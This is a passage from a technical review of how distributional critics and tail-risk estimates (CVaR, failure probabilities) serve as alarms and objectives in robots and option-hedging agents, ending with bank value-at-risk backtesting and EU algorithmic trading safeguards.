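Pooling gives a single outlying critic a large influence on the tail. Suppose four critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, and a fifth predicts an even chance of 10 or −20. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of −20 and a mean of 7. The five critics' own 10% CVaRs average 4, but the 10% CVaR of the pooled distribution is −20. Stachowicz and Levine proved that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the separate ones. The car therefore avoids actions for which the critics' predictions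 differ, as well as those that all the critics predict to be risky. A single critic that wrongly predicted a bad outcome would have the same influence, so an alarm based on the pooled tail would be sensitive but might often be wrong.

The same estimate controls the car's speed limit, which starts low and rises as the CVaR of faster driving improves. On a real figure-eight course, the car failed twice during training, compared with four times for a standard learning method, and never above 2 metres per second, compared with twice. It also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second instead of 2.92. Counts this small could easily differ by chance, but the simulations, which counted rollovers over 250,000 training steps, were much clearer:

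| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 287 | 363 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 152 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty cut rollovers by about 40%. This fits the earlier evidence that disagreement between critics adds information missing from the tail of a single critic's return distribution.

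Stachowicz and Levine also show what the critics predicted just before one simulated rollover. Four steps into the sequence, the mean return was still high, but the CVaR had fallen sharply. Only one critic in the ensemble had predicted the rollover. A designer would want a tail alarm to behave this way, and an alarm on the mean would have missed the rollover. But this is a single example, and judging such an alarm would require counting how often the CVaR fell before other rollovers and how often it fell when nothing went wrong.

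Extreme caution had a drawback here too. The car kept its speed when the policy used the worst 10% of predicted returns, but slowed a lot when it used the worst 5% or less. Slow driving might be the right response to an accurate estimate of the tail, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the estimates were bad.

### Adjusting caution in flight

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) use a critic's predictions to adjust how cautious a drone is as it flies. The drone, a 27.5-gram Crazyflie built by a team in Delft, detects obstacles with four lasers, so it often can't tell what lies ahead. The critic, an implicit quantile network running on a laptop, predicts the distribution of returns for each possible movement. The drone takes the movement with the highest CVaR at level α, and α changes during the flight.

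The signal that changes α is a *lower-tail variance*, the average squared distance between the median and the quantiles below it. With the published settings, the rule for α simplifies to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(ΔV − c))

where ΔV is the rise in this variance since the start of the flight and c sets the initial caution. If c is 3, α starts at about 0.96, so the drone maximises nearly the ordinary mean. When the variance has risen by 3, α is 0.55, and when it has risen by 6, α is 0.14.

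Because the rule uses changes in spread, it can still work when the critic always overestimates the spread by the same amount. But if a flight starts in a dangerous corner, the high variance there becomes the baseline. Like any measure of spread, the signal also misses a crash that is certain to happen, and here that would make the drone fly less cautiously.

Liu and colleagues compared the changing α with fixed values in 100 simulated environments with 12 obstacles each, and then in 15 real flights per setting across three courses:

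| Setting | Reached goal, simulation | Collided, simulation | Mean time, simulation | Collisions, real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s | 5 of 15 |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s | – |
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s | 0 of 15 |
| Changing α | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s | 0 of 15 |

On the real courses, the drone with a changing α took 14–20% less time than the most cautious one. It had no collisions in 15 flights, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 18%, so the flights don't show that the two are equally safe. They do suggest that the lower half of the distribution helped identify when caution was worthwhile. The experiments didn't include a comparison with a simpler signal, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, which the lasers already measure. A rule that lowered α whenever this distance was short might have done as well.

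In one test, the drone got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle at every caution setting. Liu and colleagues think such obstacles were probably rare in training. Changing the caution setting only changes how the drone ranks the available movements, so it can't help when the critic has no good estimate of the way out.

### A tail that covers most of the distribution

The drone's signal covers half of the distribution, and some methods described as pessimistic cover more. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that learn while a person watches and takes over when necessary. The robot receives a reward of 10 for finishing a task and -1 for a safety violation or an action that leads the person to intervene. At each step it considers several actions and takes the one with the highest average over the lowest 50% or 70% of predicted quantiles, depending on the task.

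In a simulated box-arranging task, removing this step lowered the success rate by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. In a cube-lifting task, every level from 10% to 70% led to a similar final success rate, though learning was slower at 10%. One would expect similar final success rates if the robot only needs to rank its actions correctly.

The probabilities attached to the critic's low quantiles are probably inaccurate. GAINS sets the limit κ of the quantile Huber loss to 10, to match the reward for success. The loss then squares nearly all errors, which pulls the low estimates towards the mean, as in the earlier example of rescaled rewards. This setting helps the robot learn, since the success rate fell by 30.7% without it. But an engineer who treated the quantile labelled 5% as the true 5% quantile would set the alarm threshold at the wrong level.

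### Alarms that read a failure probability

Newer robot alarms often monitor a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. ACRO, a system from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), predicts whether the current attempt will succeed. If success looks unlikely, it moves the robot back along its path, and the VLA tries again from there.

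ACRO's critic predicts how likely the task is to finish at each future moment, given that it hasn't finished yet. Adding up these rates over a period gives a total Λ, and the probability of success within that period is 1 − e^(−Λ). If the rate is 0.002 per step for the next 400 steps, Λ is 0.8 and the probability is 55%. A run that stopped too early shows only that the task took longer than the time observed, but this method lets the critic learn from that.

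The alarm combines the last eight success probabilities into a single score. Each is the mean of an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and the alarm uses no separate measure of the lower tail. As with the intensive-care patients, such a measure would add no information, because the probability of success already determines the whole distribution.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that about one successful run in five would raise an alarm. The alarm detected 76% of failures on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 85% on RoboCasa, which simulates household tasks. These figures come from the same runs that set the threshold. In separate runs of three RoboCasa tasks, the alarm detected 96.3% of failures but also went off in 29.1% of successful runs. That test also used different time limits, and an alarm has more chances to go off in a longer run.

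Reading eight values instead of one made little difference. A threshold on the latest success probability caught 95.7% of failures with 26.3% false alarms, about the same trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. The critic's lowest success probability in each run had an AUC of 0.94 on SimplerEnv and 0.97 on RoboCasa. These AUCs probably overstate how well the critic gives early warning, because a failed run continues until time runs out and its lowest value may come when failure is already obvious.

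*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) monitors two robot arms that make sandwiches with six ingredients. It outputs a smooth estimate of progress and the probability that a mistake is happening now, and only the probability triggers the alarm. In one example, the robot skipped the lettuce after a disturbance, and this probability jumped to 1.00 while the progress estimate barely moved. The progress estimate is designed to change slowly, with a training target that changes by only about 1% between samples half a second apart. An alarm based on a value estimate can therefore fail because of how the designer defined the value, even if the network learned it perfectly.

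To train the failure output, Sa and colleagues used moments when a human operator had taken control. They marked the robot's behaviour as a mistake from 1.5 seconds before each takeover, to allow for the operator's reaction time. Adding these labels to a smaller set of manual ones improved the results on 24 held-out episodes:

| Measure | Manual labels only | With operator takeovers |
|---|---|---|
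| AUC for individual frames | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistakes flagged before the takeover | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning time | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

Both versions had a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame. A typical episode lasts 73 seconds and the system checks twice a second, so an episode without mistakes would have about seven false alarms. The warning times in the table are based only on alerts that lasted for more than one check.

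The test also measures agreement with the operators, because their takeovers define what counts as a mistake. Operators are inconsistent about when they step in. Zhang and colleagues had two people watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second, and for one person 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is longer than ValueFormer's median warning time of 2.4 seconds. That warning time may partly reflect operators' slow reactions. Comparing the warnings with an independent record of when each mistake began would be a better test.

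### A humanoid with two ways out

A humanoid robot attempting a flip has less than a second to respond when something goes wrong. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, gave theirs two fallbacks. One policy abandons the flip and tries to land on the robot's feet, and the other accepts a fall and protects the head and hands. Their system, VAPS, estimates the probability that the robot will avoid a fall over the next second. It does this separately for the flip policy and the landing policy:

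1. If the flip's probability is above 0.2, the robot continues.
2. If it isn't, and the landing policy's probability is above 0.87, the robot tries to land.
3. Otherwise, the robot starts a protective fall.

These predictors also estimate probabilities rather than the tails of a return distribution. Having a separate predictor for each policy matters because a robot may be unable to complete a flip from a state where it can still land safely. To train the predictors, Ju and colleagues simulated each policy from the states where it would take control during deployment. They found that this choice of starting states affected switching between policies more than the network's design, input history length and sensors combined.

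On a simulated Unitree G1 robot, VAPS detected 91.7% of falls, an average of 0.42 seconds in advance. Predictors trained only on whether the whole attempt would end in a fall detected 79–86%, between 0.21 and 0.32 seconds in advance. All had false-alarm rates below 1%. On a real LimX Oli robot, VAPS correctly classified 13 side flips, five of which failed. Thirteen flips are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, but the result is encouraging for a predictor trained entirely in simulation.

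Across all these robots, the systems that use the shape of the return distribution do so to choose actions, while the alarms use a single probability:

| System | What it reads | Lower tail? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal walker | Weighted average of all quantiles | In part | Training |
| Mobile manipulator | Weighted average of quantiles, or CVaR | In part | Training |
| RACER | CVaR of pooled critics | Yes | Training |
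| GAINS | Average of the lowest 50–70% of quantiles | Barely | Choosing actions while learning |
| Nano-drone | Spread of the lower half | In part | Adjusting caution in flight |
| ACRO | Probability of success | No | Triggering another attempt |
| ValueFormer | Probability of a mistake now | No | Alerting an operator |
| VAPS | Probability of no fall within a second | No | Triggering a fallback |

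SEVI, the robot-arm system with two thresholds, also uses a probability, combined with an uncertainty score. This is a sensible choice because a probability of failure is easier to learn than a distribution, and an engineer can check it by counting failures. However, it leaves out severity. VAPS treats all falls the same, although some are much harder on the robot than others. A critic that predicted the distribution of impact forces could help it choose the gentler fallback, but only if the predicted tail were accurate.

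### Detectors without a value estimate

Lee and colleagues describe two other failure detectors, both from 2025, that don't predict returns or success over time. SAFE predicts failure from a VLA's internal features, the numbers the network computes while producing an action. FIPER combines the novelty of the robot's observations with the uncertainty of its actions.

SAFE and ACRO both use the VLA's internal features as input, and differ mainly in what the network learns to predict. ACRO's critic learns to predict when the task will be finished, and its training encourages the prediction for an action to match the prediction for the state that follows. This lets ACRO compare earlier states and choose where to resume, which a failure score alone doesn't allow.

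An engineer can build a novelty score from successful runs alone, whereas a critic trained on few failures has little basis for predicting them. But novelty isn't the same as danger, as the power-grid study showed, and a grasp that looks familiar may still slip. A novelty score and a critic could complement each other, as the predicted tail and disagreement between critics do.

None of these robot studies compared its alarm with SAFE or FIPER on the same runs, so there is no basis for ranking them. ValueFormer's evaluation included no outside detector at all. The closest comparison is between ACRO and CycleVLA, which asks a general vision-language model whether each part of a task has succeeded and moves the robot back if it hasn't. Lee and colleagues adapted CycleVLA to use the same robot policies:

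| Tasks | No intervention | CycleVLA | ACRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, all tasks | 49.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| SimplerEnv, eggplant in basket | 36.7% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| RoboCasa, all tasks | 60.7% | 57.3% | 68.0% |

The figures are success rates. ACRO did better on both benchmarks overall, but CycleVLA was clearly better at putting an eggplant in a basket. On RoboCasa, the robot did worse with CycleVLA than with no intervention. The two systems differ in when they intervene and where they send the robot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the alarm. The adapted version of CycleVLA also lacked the special training its designers gave the robot's policy.

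### When does an alarm improve the outcome?

An intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. In 600 RoboCasa runs, ACRO succeeded in 70 that the unassisted robot had failed and failed in 26 that the unassisted robot had completed, for a net gain of 44. Moving the robot back on a fixed schedule, with no alarm, gained 50 successes and lost 57, for a net loss of 7. Both methods intervened about once per run on average. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the paired runs weren't always identical before the first intervention, but the contrast suggests that ACRO's critic chose better times to intervene and better places to restart from.

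The benefit varied by task. ACRO gained 33 successes and lost four on tasks that involved opening and closing things, but it gained 17 and lost 14 on pick-and-place tasks. One possible reason is that ACRO moves the arm back without resetting the objects. If the robot has knocked over a cup, an earlier arm position may no longer be as promising as the critic predicted when the cup was upright. On a real robot, successes rose from 26 to 39 out of 60 attempts.

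The results for VAPS show how much depends on the fallback. Ju and colleagues tested the same alarm with different responses on the simulated G1, under strong disturbances:

| Response to the alarm | Flip succeeded | Robot fell | Head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Always try to land | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Always fall protectively | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
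| VAPS | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The alarm went off at the same moments in the last three rows, yet the share of runs that ended in a fall ranged from 7.4% to 40.4%. An operator who cared most about avoiding falls would choose to land every time, while one who wanted to protect the cameras in the head would choose VAPS. Always trying to land also made the remaining falls worse, with an average peak force on the robot's head of 1,076 newtons, compared with 955 without an alarm and 29 with VAPS.

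All three responses also lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or about 4% of the flips that would have succeeded. The designers had allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but they measured it on stable runs. Under strong disturbances, more successful flips probably look like failures briefly.

A detection score doesn't show whether intervening would help, because it compares the alarm only with what happens when nobody intervenes. Suppose a robot has dropped a cup off the table. It is certain to fail, so a good detector rates this state as the riskiest, but moving the arm back won't help. In another state, the robot has a poor grip and a 50% chance of success, which a second grasp would raise to 90%. The detector correctly rates this state as less risky, although intervening is worthwhile here. In a third state, the robot has a 40% chance of success, which an intervention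 would lower to 25%. An alarm there reasonably predicts failure, but the intervention it triggers does harm.

The benefit of an intervention is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it, from the same state. An engineer can measure this by restarting a simulator from that state, as in Prasad's audit, and running it with and without the intervention. RESCUE (2026) restored robot states and tried interventions, using 128,340 branches from 1,562 episodes, or about 82 per episode.

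ACRO also defines the benefit of moving back as the predicted success after doing so minus the predicted success of carrying on. But its alarm uses only the prediction for carrying on, because searching for a better state at every step would take too long. When the alarm goes off, the robot moves to the recorded state with the highest predicted success, and the published procedure doesn't require this to be higher than the prediction for carrying on. Adding that check would take little computation and might prevent some of the spoiled runs.

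### A worked example

Whether an alarm is worth having also depends on how often the robot fails. Let f be the failure rate, d the share of failures detected and a the share of successful runs with a false alarm. An intervention rescues a failing run with probability r and spoils a successful one with probability h. If each intervention costs c, measured in successful runs, the net gain per run is

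f·d·r − (1 − f)·a·h − c·(f·d + (1 − f)·a)

ACRO's results give rough values for r and h. The unassisted robot failed in 236 of the 600 RoboCasa runs. With d = 85% and a = 20%, the alarm would go off in about 200 of those failed runs and about 73 of the 364 successful ones. The total of 273 is close to the 284 runs in which ACRO moved the robot back. The 70 rescued runs are then about 35% of the correct alarms (r), and the 26 spoiled runs are about 36% of the false alarms (h).

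The table applies these rates to 10,000 runs, with r and h both at 35%. The last column assumes that each intervention costs a tenth of a successful run, for example in lost time:

| Failure rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled | Net successes | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,400 | 1,200 | 1,190 | 420 | +770 | +310 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 1,600 | 595 | 560 | +35 | −295 |
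| 4% | 340 | 1,920 | 119 | 672 | −553 | −779 |

The monitor detects 85% of failures in every row, but it is useful only for the robot that fails often. Even without costs, it does more harm than good once the failure rate is below about 19%. If a team improves its robot's policy but keeps the old threshold, the monitor could therefore become harmful. The threshold has to become stricter as the robot improves, although the monitor will then miss more of the remaining failures.

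A gentler intervention would also help, such as calling a person who looks before acting and never spoils a good run. With the same rescue rate and cost, this would turn a loss of 295 at a 20% failure rate into a gain of 265. At a 4% failure rate, it would still lose 107, because the person would answer 1,920 false alarms to rescue 119 runs. If each failure destroyed an expensive robot, those rescues could still be worth the effort. The formula would then need a larger value for each rescue, which depends on the severity of failures as well as their probability.

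## How well do tail estimates work in finance?

Several finance studies show that training an agent with a predicted lower tail can reduce its losses in bad markets, but they rarely test whether the prediction is accurate. This is surprising, because severity is easy to measure when the reward is money, and banks have been checking forecasts of their worst losses against actual results since the 1990s.

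### What a hedging agent does

An *option* gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price in the future. Suppose a bank charges a client $200 for the right to buy 100 shares in a month at today's price of $50. At first, each $1 rise in the share price costs the bank about $50, a sensitivity traders call *delta*. The bank can offset this loss by buying 50 shares, a strategy called *delta hedging*.

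The offset works only for small price moves. If the price jumps to $60 before the bank can trade again, the option costs it about $1,000 and the shares gain $500, so the bank is down about $300 after counting the $200 it charged. If the price drops to $40, the option is almost worthless but the shares lose $500, so the bank is again down about $300. Adjusting the number of shares more often would reduce these losses, but every trade costs money.

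A hedging agent decides how many shares to hold at each trading date. Its return is the total profit or loss on the options and shares, minus trading costs. Most returns are modest, but a crash can cause losses large enough to threaten the trading desk, so designers often train these agents to optimize value-at-risk or CVaR instead of the mean return. Finance papers often call the 5% CVaR the 95% CVaR.

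### From the critic to the trade

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, built an agent for a firm that buys and sells options on the S&P 500 share index. The agent chooses a hedge ratio between −0.2 and 2, where 1 means ordinary delta hedging. It learns from two distributional critics:

1. Each critic receives the index level, the delta of the firm's options and a proposed hedge ratio, and predicts 99 quantiles of the remaining profit or loss.
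2. At each quantile level, the algorithm keeps the lower of the two predictions.
3. It adds up the quantiles in the lowest 5%, which gives a multiple of the 5% CVaR.
4. It adjusts the policy towards hedge ratios that raise this sum.

Only one of the 99 quantiles represents the worst 1%, so training on the 1% CVaR would be the same as training on the 1% quantile.

A critic can supply other measures in the same way. In *Hedging Beyond the Mean*, Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to hedge a seven-year note that pays monthly interest unless a bank index has fallen too far, and that may end early if the index does well. Their critic predicts 100 quantiles, and the agent's objective is the average of the 5% and 95% value-at-risk. A better upper end of the distribution can therefore offset a worse lower end.

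Chen and colleagues' critics are better suited to training an agent than to warning of tail risk. Keeping the lower of two predictions makes the agent cautious but biases the forecast. The critics also don't receive the market's recent volatility or the number of days left, because Chen and colleagues limited the inputs to avoid overfitting to a small number of crises. As a result, for the same index level, delta and hedge ratio, the critics predict the same tail with 39 days left as with one, which can't be right in both cases.

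### A test on real prices

The agent trained on index and option prices from 1996 to 2017. The test period ran from January 2018 to August 2023, which included the COVID-19 crash and the long decline of 2022. Each episode replayed 40 trading days of real prices while simulated client orders arrived at random. The agent adjusted its hedge once a day and paid 0.03% of the value of each trade.

Averaged over five training runs, the agent's 5% CVaR was −77.7, compared with −80.2 for delta hedging. This is a reduction of 3.1% in the tail loss, and all five runs showed some improvement. The benefit depended on the market:

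| Market over the 40 days | Agent's 5% CVaR | Delta hedging's 5% CVaR | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −184.0 | −201.9 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm and falling | −64.6 | −67.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | −54.7 | −50.9 | 7.4% larger |
| Volatile and rising | −134.6 | −122.5 | 9.9% larger |
| All episodes | −77.7 | −80.2 | 3.1% smaller |

"Volatile" here means the most volatile tenth of episodes. When the client options would lose money in a rising market, the agent bought slightly fewer shares than a full hedge required. The firm therefore tended to gain when the index fell and lose when it rose, which is why the agent did better in falling markets. Chen and colleagues compare this to insurance, with an average cost of 0.65 per episode.

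A simple bet on falling prices would have some of the same effect, so they also tested six fixed rules, with settings chosen on the training data. The best rule improved the CVaR by 1.3 points, about half of the agent's 2.5-point improvement. A constant bet with the same average size as the agent's did 1.2 points worse than the agent, so the agent had learned something about when to leave the book exposed.

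An operator can't use the table to decide when to switch the agent off, because each episode's market type is known only after its 40 days end. The operator would first have to predict whether the market will rise or fall.

The agent's advantage on the 1% quantile was less clear. An agent trained on that quantile improved it by an average of 0.4 points, with the three runs ranging from 0.6 points worse to 2.0 points better. This fits the earlier evidence that critics learn little about the far tail, though the test data also contain few outcomes that extreme.

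### How much one market history can show

The test had 1,386 possible starting dates, but episodes that start a day apart share 39 of their 40 days, so one crash can appear in dozens of them. The test period contains only about 35 non-overlapping episodes, and the worst 5% of those is fewer than two. The large gain in volatile, falling markets probably depends heavily on the crash of March 2020.

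When Chen and colleagues resampled the starting dates as if each were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 1.1 to 3.8 points. When they resampled blocks of 63 trading days, which keeps most of a crash together, the interval widened to −2.1 to 8.1 points. The wider interval is more realistic, and it includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the agent would beat delta hedging in another period. The agreement between the five training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because all five used the same market history.

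Simulations give an idea of how much data is enough. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) trained hedging policies on limited sets of recorded price paths. When the training tail contained only about 20 paths, the policy's CVaR was 5.8% better on those paths than on new ones. The gap fell to 0.09% with the largest samples. The years from 1996 to 2017 contain about 139 separate 40-day periods, so only about seven are in the worst 5%.

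### Training on simulated prices

A simulator can supply as many price paths as an engineer wants, but they may lack what makes real markets dangerous. Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in several markets and tested every version on the real prices of 2018 to 2023:

| Training market | Tail loss compared with delta hedging | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real prices and real option quotes | 3.3% smaller | 2.9% to 3.8% smaller |
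| Real prices, options valued by a formula | 1.9% smaller | 1.5% to 2.2% smaller |
| Simulated prices, changing volatility | 1.1% smaller | 0.3% to 1.7% smaller |
| Simulated prices, constant volatility | 1.0% larger | 0.1% to 1.5% larger |
| The same, with the test period's volatility | No change | 1.2% larger to 0.8% smaller |

The agent trained with constant volatility learned to do almost the same as delta hedging. In its simulated market, large moves were rare and didn't cluster, so it had no reason to prepare for a crash. The last row shows that the wrong level of volatility wasn't the main problem. Even when the simulator used the test period's volatility, which nobody could have known in advance, the agent only matched delta hedging.

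A financial crisis changes the dynamics, as worn brakes do for the warehouse robot. A critic trained only on calm simulated prices will predict too mild a tail during a real crisis, because the index level and the delta of the options can look the same in both markets. Training on real prices reduces this problem, but the next crisis may not resemble any in the data.

### The CVaR of each date and of the final result

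Cherrat and colleagues explain why applying CVaR one step at a time, as bootstrapping does with values, doesn't give the hedge with the best CVaR for the final result. This rule takes the CVaR of the result on the last trading date, treats that number as the outcome when it takes the CVaR on the date before, and continues back to the start.

Suppose the total error of a hedge over a month is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Its 10% CVaR is −17.5. If the error builds up in independent, equal steps, the date-by-date rule adds up the CVaRs of the steps:

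| Trading dates | CVaR of each step | Date-by-date total | CVaR of the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.5 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| 10 | −5.5 | −55.5 | −17.5 |
| 30 | −3.2 | −96.1 | −17.5 |

The final risk is the same in every row. The date-by-date total is larger because it assumes an average bad result on every date, but good and bad dates partly cancel out.

The rule also ignores the agent's profits and losses so far, which a hedger should take into account to get the best CVaR for the whole month. After a large loss, the final result is almost certain to be in the tail, so reducing its spread is no longer worth the trading costs. After a large profit, only a severe reversal could put the result in the tail. In one simulated problem, differences in past profit or loss typically changed the best holding by about 0.16 of a share per option.

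Cherrat and colleagues measured the cost of ignoring this. They simulated the sale of one 30-day option with ten trading dates and a trading cost of 1%, and calculated nearly optimal hedges on a grid. The results are percentages of the share price and leave out the money received for the option:

| Hedge | 50% CVaR | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the final result | −4.20 | −5.11 |
| CVaR applied date by date | −4.55 | −5.54 |
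| Delta hedging | −4.96 | −5.98 |
| No hedging | −4.59 | −10.45 |

At both levels, applying CVaR date by date made the tail loss 8.4% larger than necessary, though it was still better than delta hedging.

The error would be more serious in a monitor, because a monitor that used the date-by-date figure could show risk rising while the real risk fell. For a delta hedge without trading costs, increasing trading dates from 5 to 100 improved the 50% CVaR of the final result from −0.64 to −0.15, but the date-by-date figure worsened from −0.93 to −1.32.

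Reading the CVaR of all remaining profit and loss from a critic avoids this exaggeration. But choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state still doesn't optimise the final result, as Lim and Malik's gambling example showed. Chen and colleagues' agent has the same weakness. It is trained on the predicted CVaR averaged over many states, which they describe as a substitute for the CVaR of a whole episode, and it doesn't observe its profit or loss so far.

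### A better hedge is not an accurate warning

The studies mostly judge a critic by the losses of the agent it trains. In EX-DRL, the hedging method that adds a Pareto tail to a quantile critic, Malekzadeh and colleagues used other options to reduce *gamma*, which measures how quickly delta changes. They compared agents with and without the Pareto tail on 5,000 simulated scenarios. With a volatility of 50%, the agents trained on the 1% quantile had these results:

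| Profit or loss | With Pareto tail | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.00 | −5.08 |
| Standard deviation | 2.62 | 3.82 |
| 1% quantile | −12.66 | −14.47 |

The Pareto tail reduced the loss at the 1% quantile by about an eighth without worsening the mean. At low and medium volatility, the two methods did about equally well. Malekzadeh and colleagues conclude that the Pareto tail makes estimates of extreme quantiles more precise. But they measured quantiles of the agents' actual results and didn't compare them with the critics' predictions. A critic that overestimated the risk could have led to the same improvement. They also tested the agents on simulated prices with constant volatility, and training in that kind of market prepared Chen and colleagues' agent poorly for real prices.

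*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) combines an implicit quantile network with a separate safety layer. Training draws low quantile levels more often than usual. The safety layer replaces each proposed trade with the closest one within limits on exposure and trade size. In simulated markets, the worst 1–3% of results were better than with the safety layer alone, and typical results were about the same.

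Zhang's system also has runtime triggers, but they don't use the predicted tail. They respond when the safety layer repeatedly fails to find a trade within the limits, when trades stay close to the maximum size, or when too many trades conflict with a set of pricing signals. In the last case, the system can switch to a simpler hedge. These events are easy to check, so they make sensible alarms, but the results don't show whether the critic's CVaR could also serve as one.

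Cherrat and colleagues tested a critic's tail estimates more directly. They trained three critics with 64 quantiles on the returns of a fixed hedge, then compared the CVaR that each predicted at the start with the results of 200,000 simulated price paths. The conditions were favourable because the hedge never changed and the critics learned from complete returns without bootstrapping. Their predictions were still too optimistic on all nine risk measures tested, by about 12% for the 1% CVaR and by 0.6% to 3.8% for measures close to the mean.

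Part of the error in the 1% CVaR probably comes from the number of quantiles. Only the lowest of the 64, at the 0.78% level, falls below 1%, so the estimate depends on that one value. An engineer could allow for a constant error of 12%, but the test measured the error only at the start of the hedge, and an alarm has to work on every later date, including after a crash has begun.

In a separate test, such critics were much more useful for choosing trades. The agent could trade only in whole lots and paid a fixed fee each time, so trading rarely was important. At each date it tried out possible holdings one step ahead and used the critic to predict what would follow. Its 10% CVaR was −4.07, compared with −4.35 for rounded delta hedging and −4.02 for the best known hedge. Closing most of the gap between those two hedges required the critic only to rank the possible trades correctly. At the 50%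 level, the same approach closed only 28% of the gap at first and 3% after further passes.

A policy can learn to hedge well without a critic. When the simulator could calculate how each trade affected the final result, the best learning method adjusted the policy directly to improve the CVaR over thousands of simulated paths. With ten trading dates, it came within 2% of the reference hedges, but it produced no forecast that an alarm could use.

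### How banks count exceptions

Banks test a value-at-risk model by counting how often losses exceed its predictions. Each day, the model predicts a loss that should be exceeded only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions, but chance alone will often produce more or fewer.

The Basel Committee's rules sort the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. In the yellow zone, the bank usually has to hold more capital, and in the red zone supervisors presume that the model is faulty. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

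| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test almost never puts an accurate model in the red zone, and it catches a model with five times the stated rate of exceptions. But a model with twice the stated rate still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone, because a year of data is too little to detect an error of that size reliably.

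The count of value-at-risk exceptions, like the quantile itself, doesn't reflect how large the losses were. Checking CVaR would require comparing the average loss on exception days with the forecast, and there may be only two or three such days a year. The Basel Committee kept counting value-at-risk exceptions even after it moved its capital rules to expected shortfall, another name for CVaR.

The count also doesn't show when the exceptions happen. Suppose two models each have four exceptions in 250 days. One has them months apart, while the other has them on four consecutive days during a crash. Both are in the green zone, but the second model's risk estimates didn't adjust when the market became more dangerous.

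Peter Christoffersen's 1998 independence test can distinguish the two models. It checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. For the second model, three of the four days after an exception were also exceptions, compared with one of the 245 other days. The test statistic is about 23.5, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. For the model with separated exceptions, the statistic is about 0.1. Clustered exceptions are a financial example of the problem described earlier with robots, where a forecast is right on average but wrong in the dangerous states.

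### Testing a critic's 1% quantile

An engineer could apply the same count to a distributional critic:

1. Freeze the agent and the critic, and record the critic's 1% quantile at the start of an episode.
2. Let the agent hedge until the end of the episode and add up its profit and loss.
3. Count an exception if the result is below the recorded quantile.
4. Repeat this for 250 episodes that don't overlap, then check both the number of exceptions and whether they cluster.

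No hedging study appears to have counted how often returns fell below the critics' quantiles. Chen et al. and Malekzadeh et al. report the results of the hedges but not this count. Cherrat et al. come closest, by comparing predicted and simulated CVaR.

The full test can't be run on real prices for a 40-day hedge because it would take 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years. The S&P 500 data from 1996 to August 2023 contain only about 174 separate 40-day periods, and most of those would also be training data. If the test used only the 35 periods since 2018, finding no exceptions would be weak evidence that the critic is accurate. An accurate critic would have a 70% chance of that result, but a critic whose true exception rate was 5% would still have a 17% chance.

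Starting a new episode every day would provide more results but little more information. A crash would cause exceptions in many overlapping episodes, so even an accurate critic could fail a test for clustering. Replaying the same prices with different client orders has a similar limit, because every replay contains the same crashes.

A shorter forecast is easier to test. An engineer could train a second critic to predict only the next day's profit or loss, which would give about 250 separate results a year. This would show whether the forecast responds when markets become volatile, though it would miss losses that build up over several days. The engineer could also run the full test in a simulator, with as many episodes as necessary. Passing would show that the critic had learned the simulated market, but it would be only weak evidence of how the critic would perform in a real crisis.

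### Halting a trading algorithm

Regulators require safeguards that are simpler than tail estimates. Since 2018, European Union standards have required a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Its systems must also switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns them back on. Neither rule requires a forecast of the worst losses. A tail alarm could warn earlier, but it would not replace these controls.

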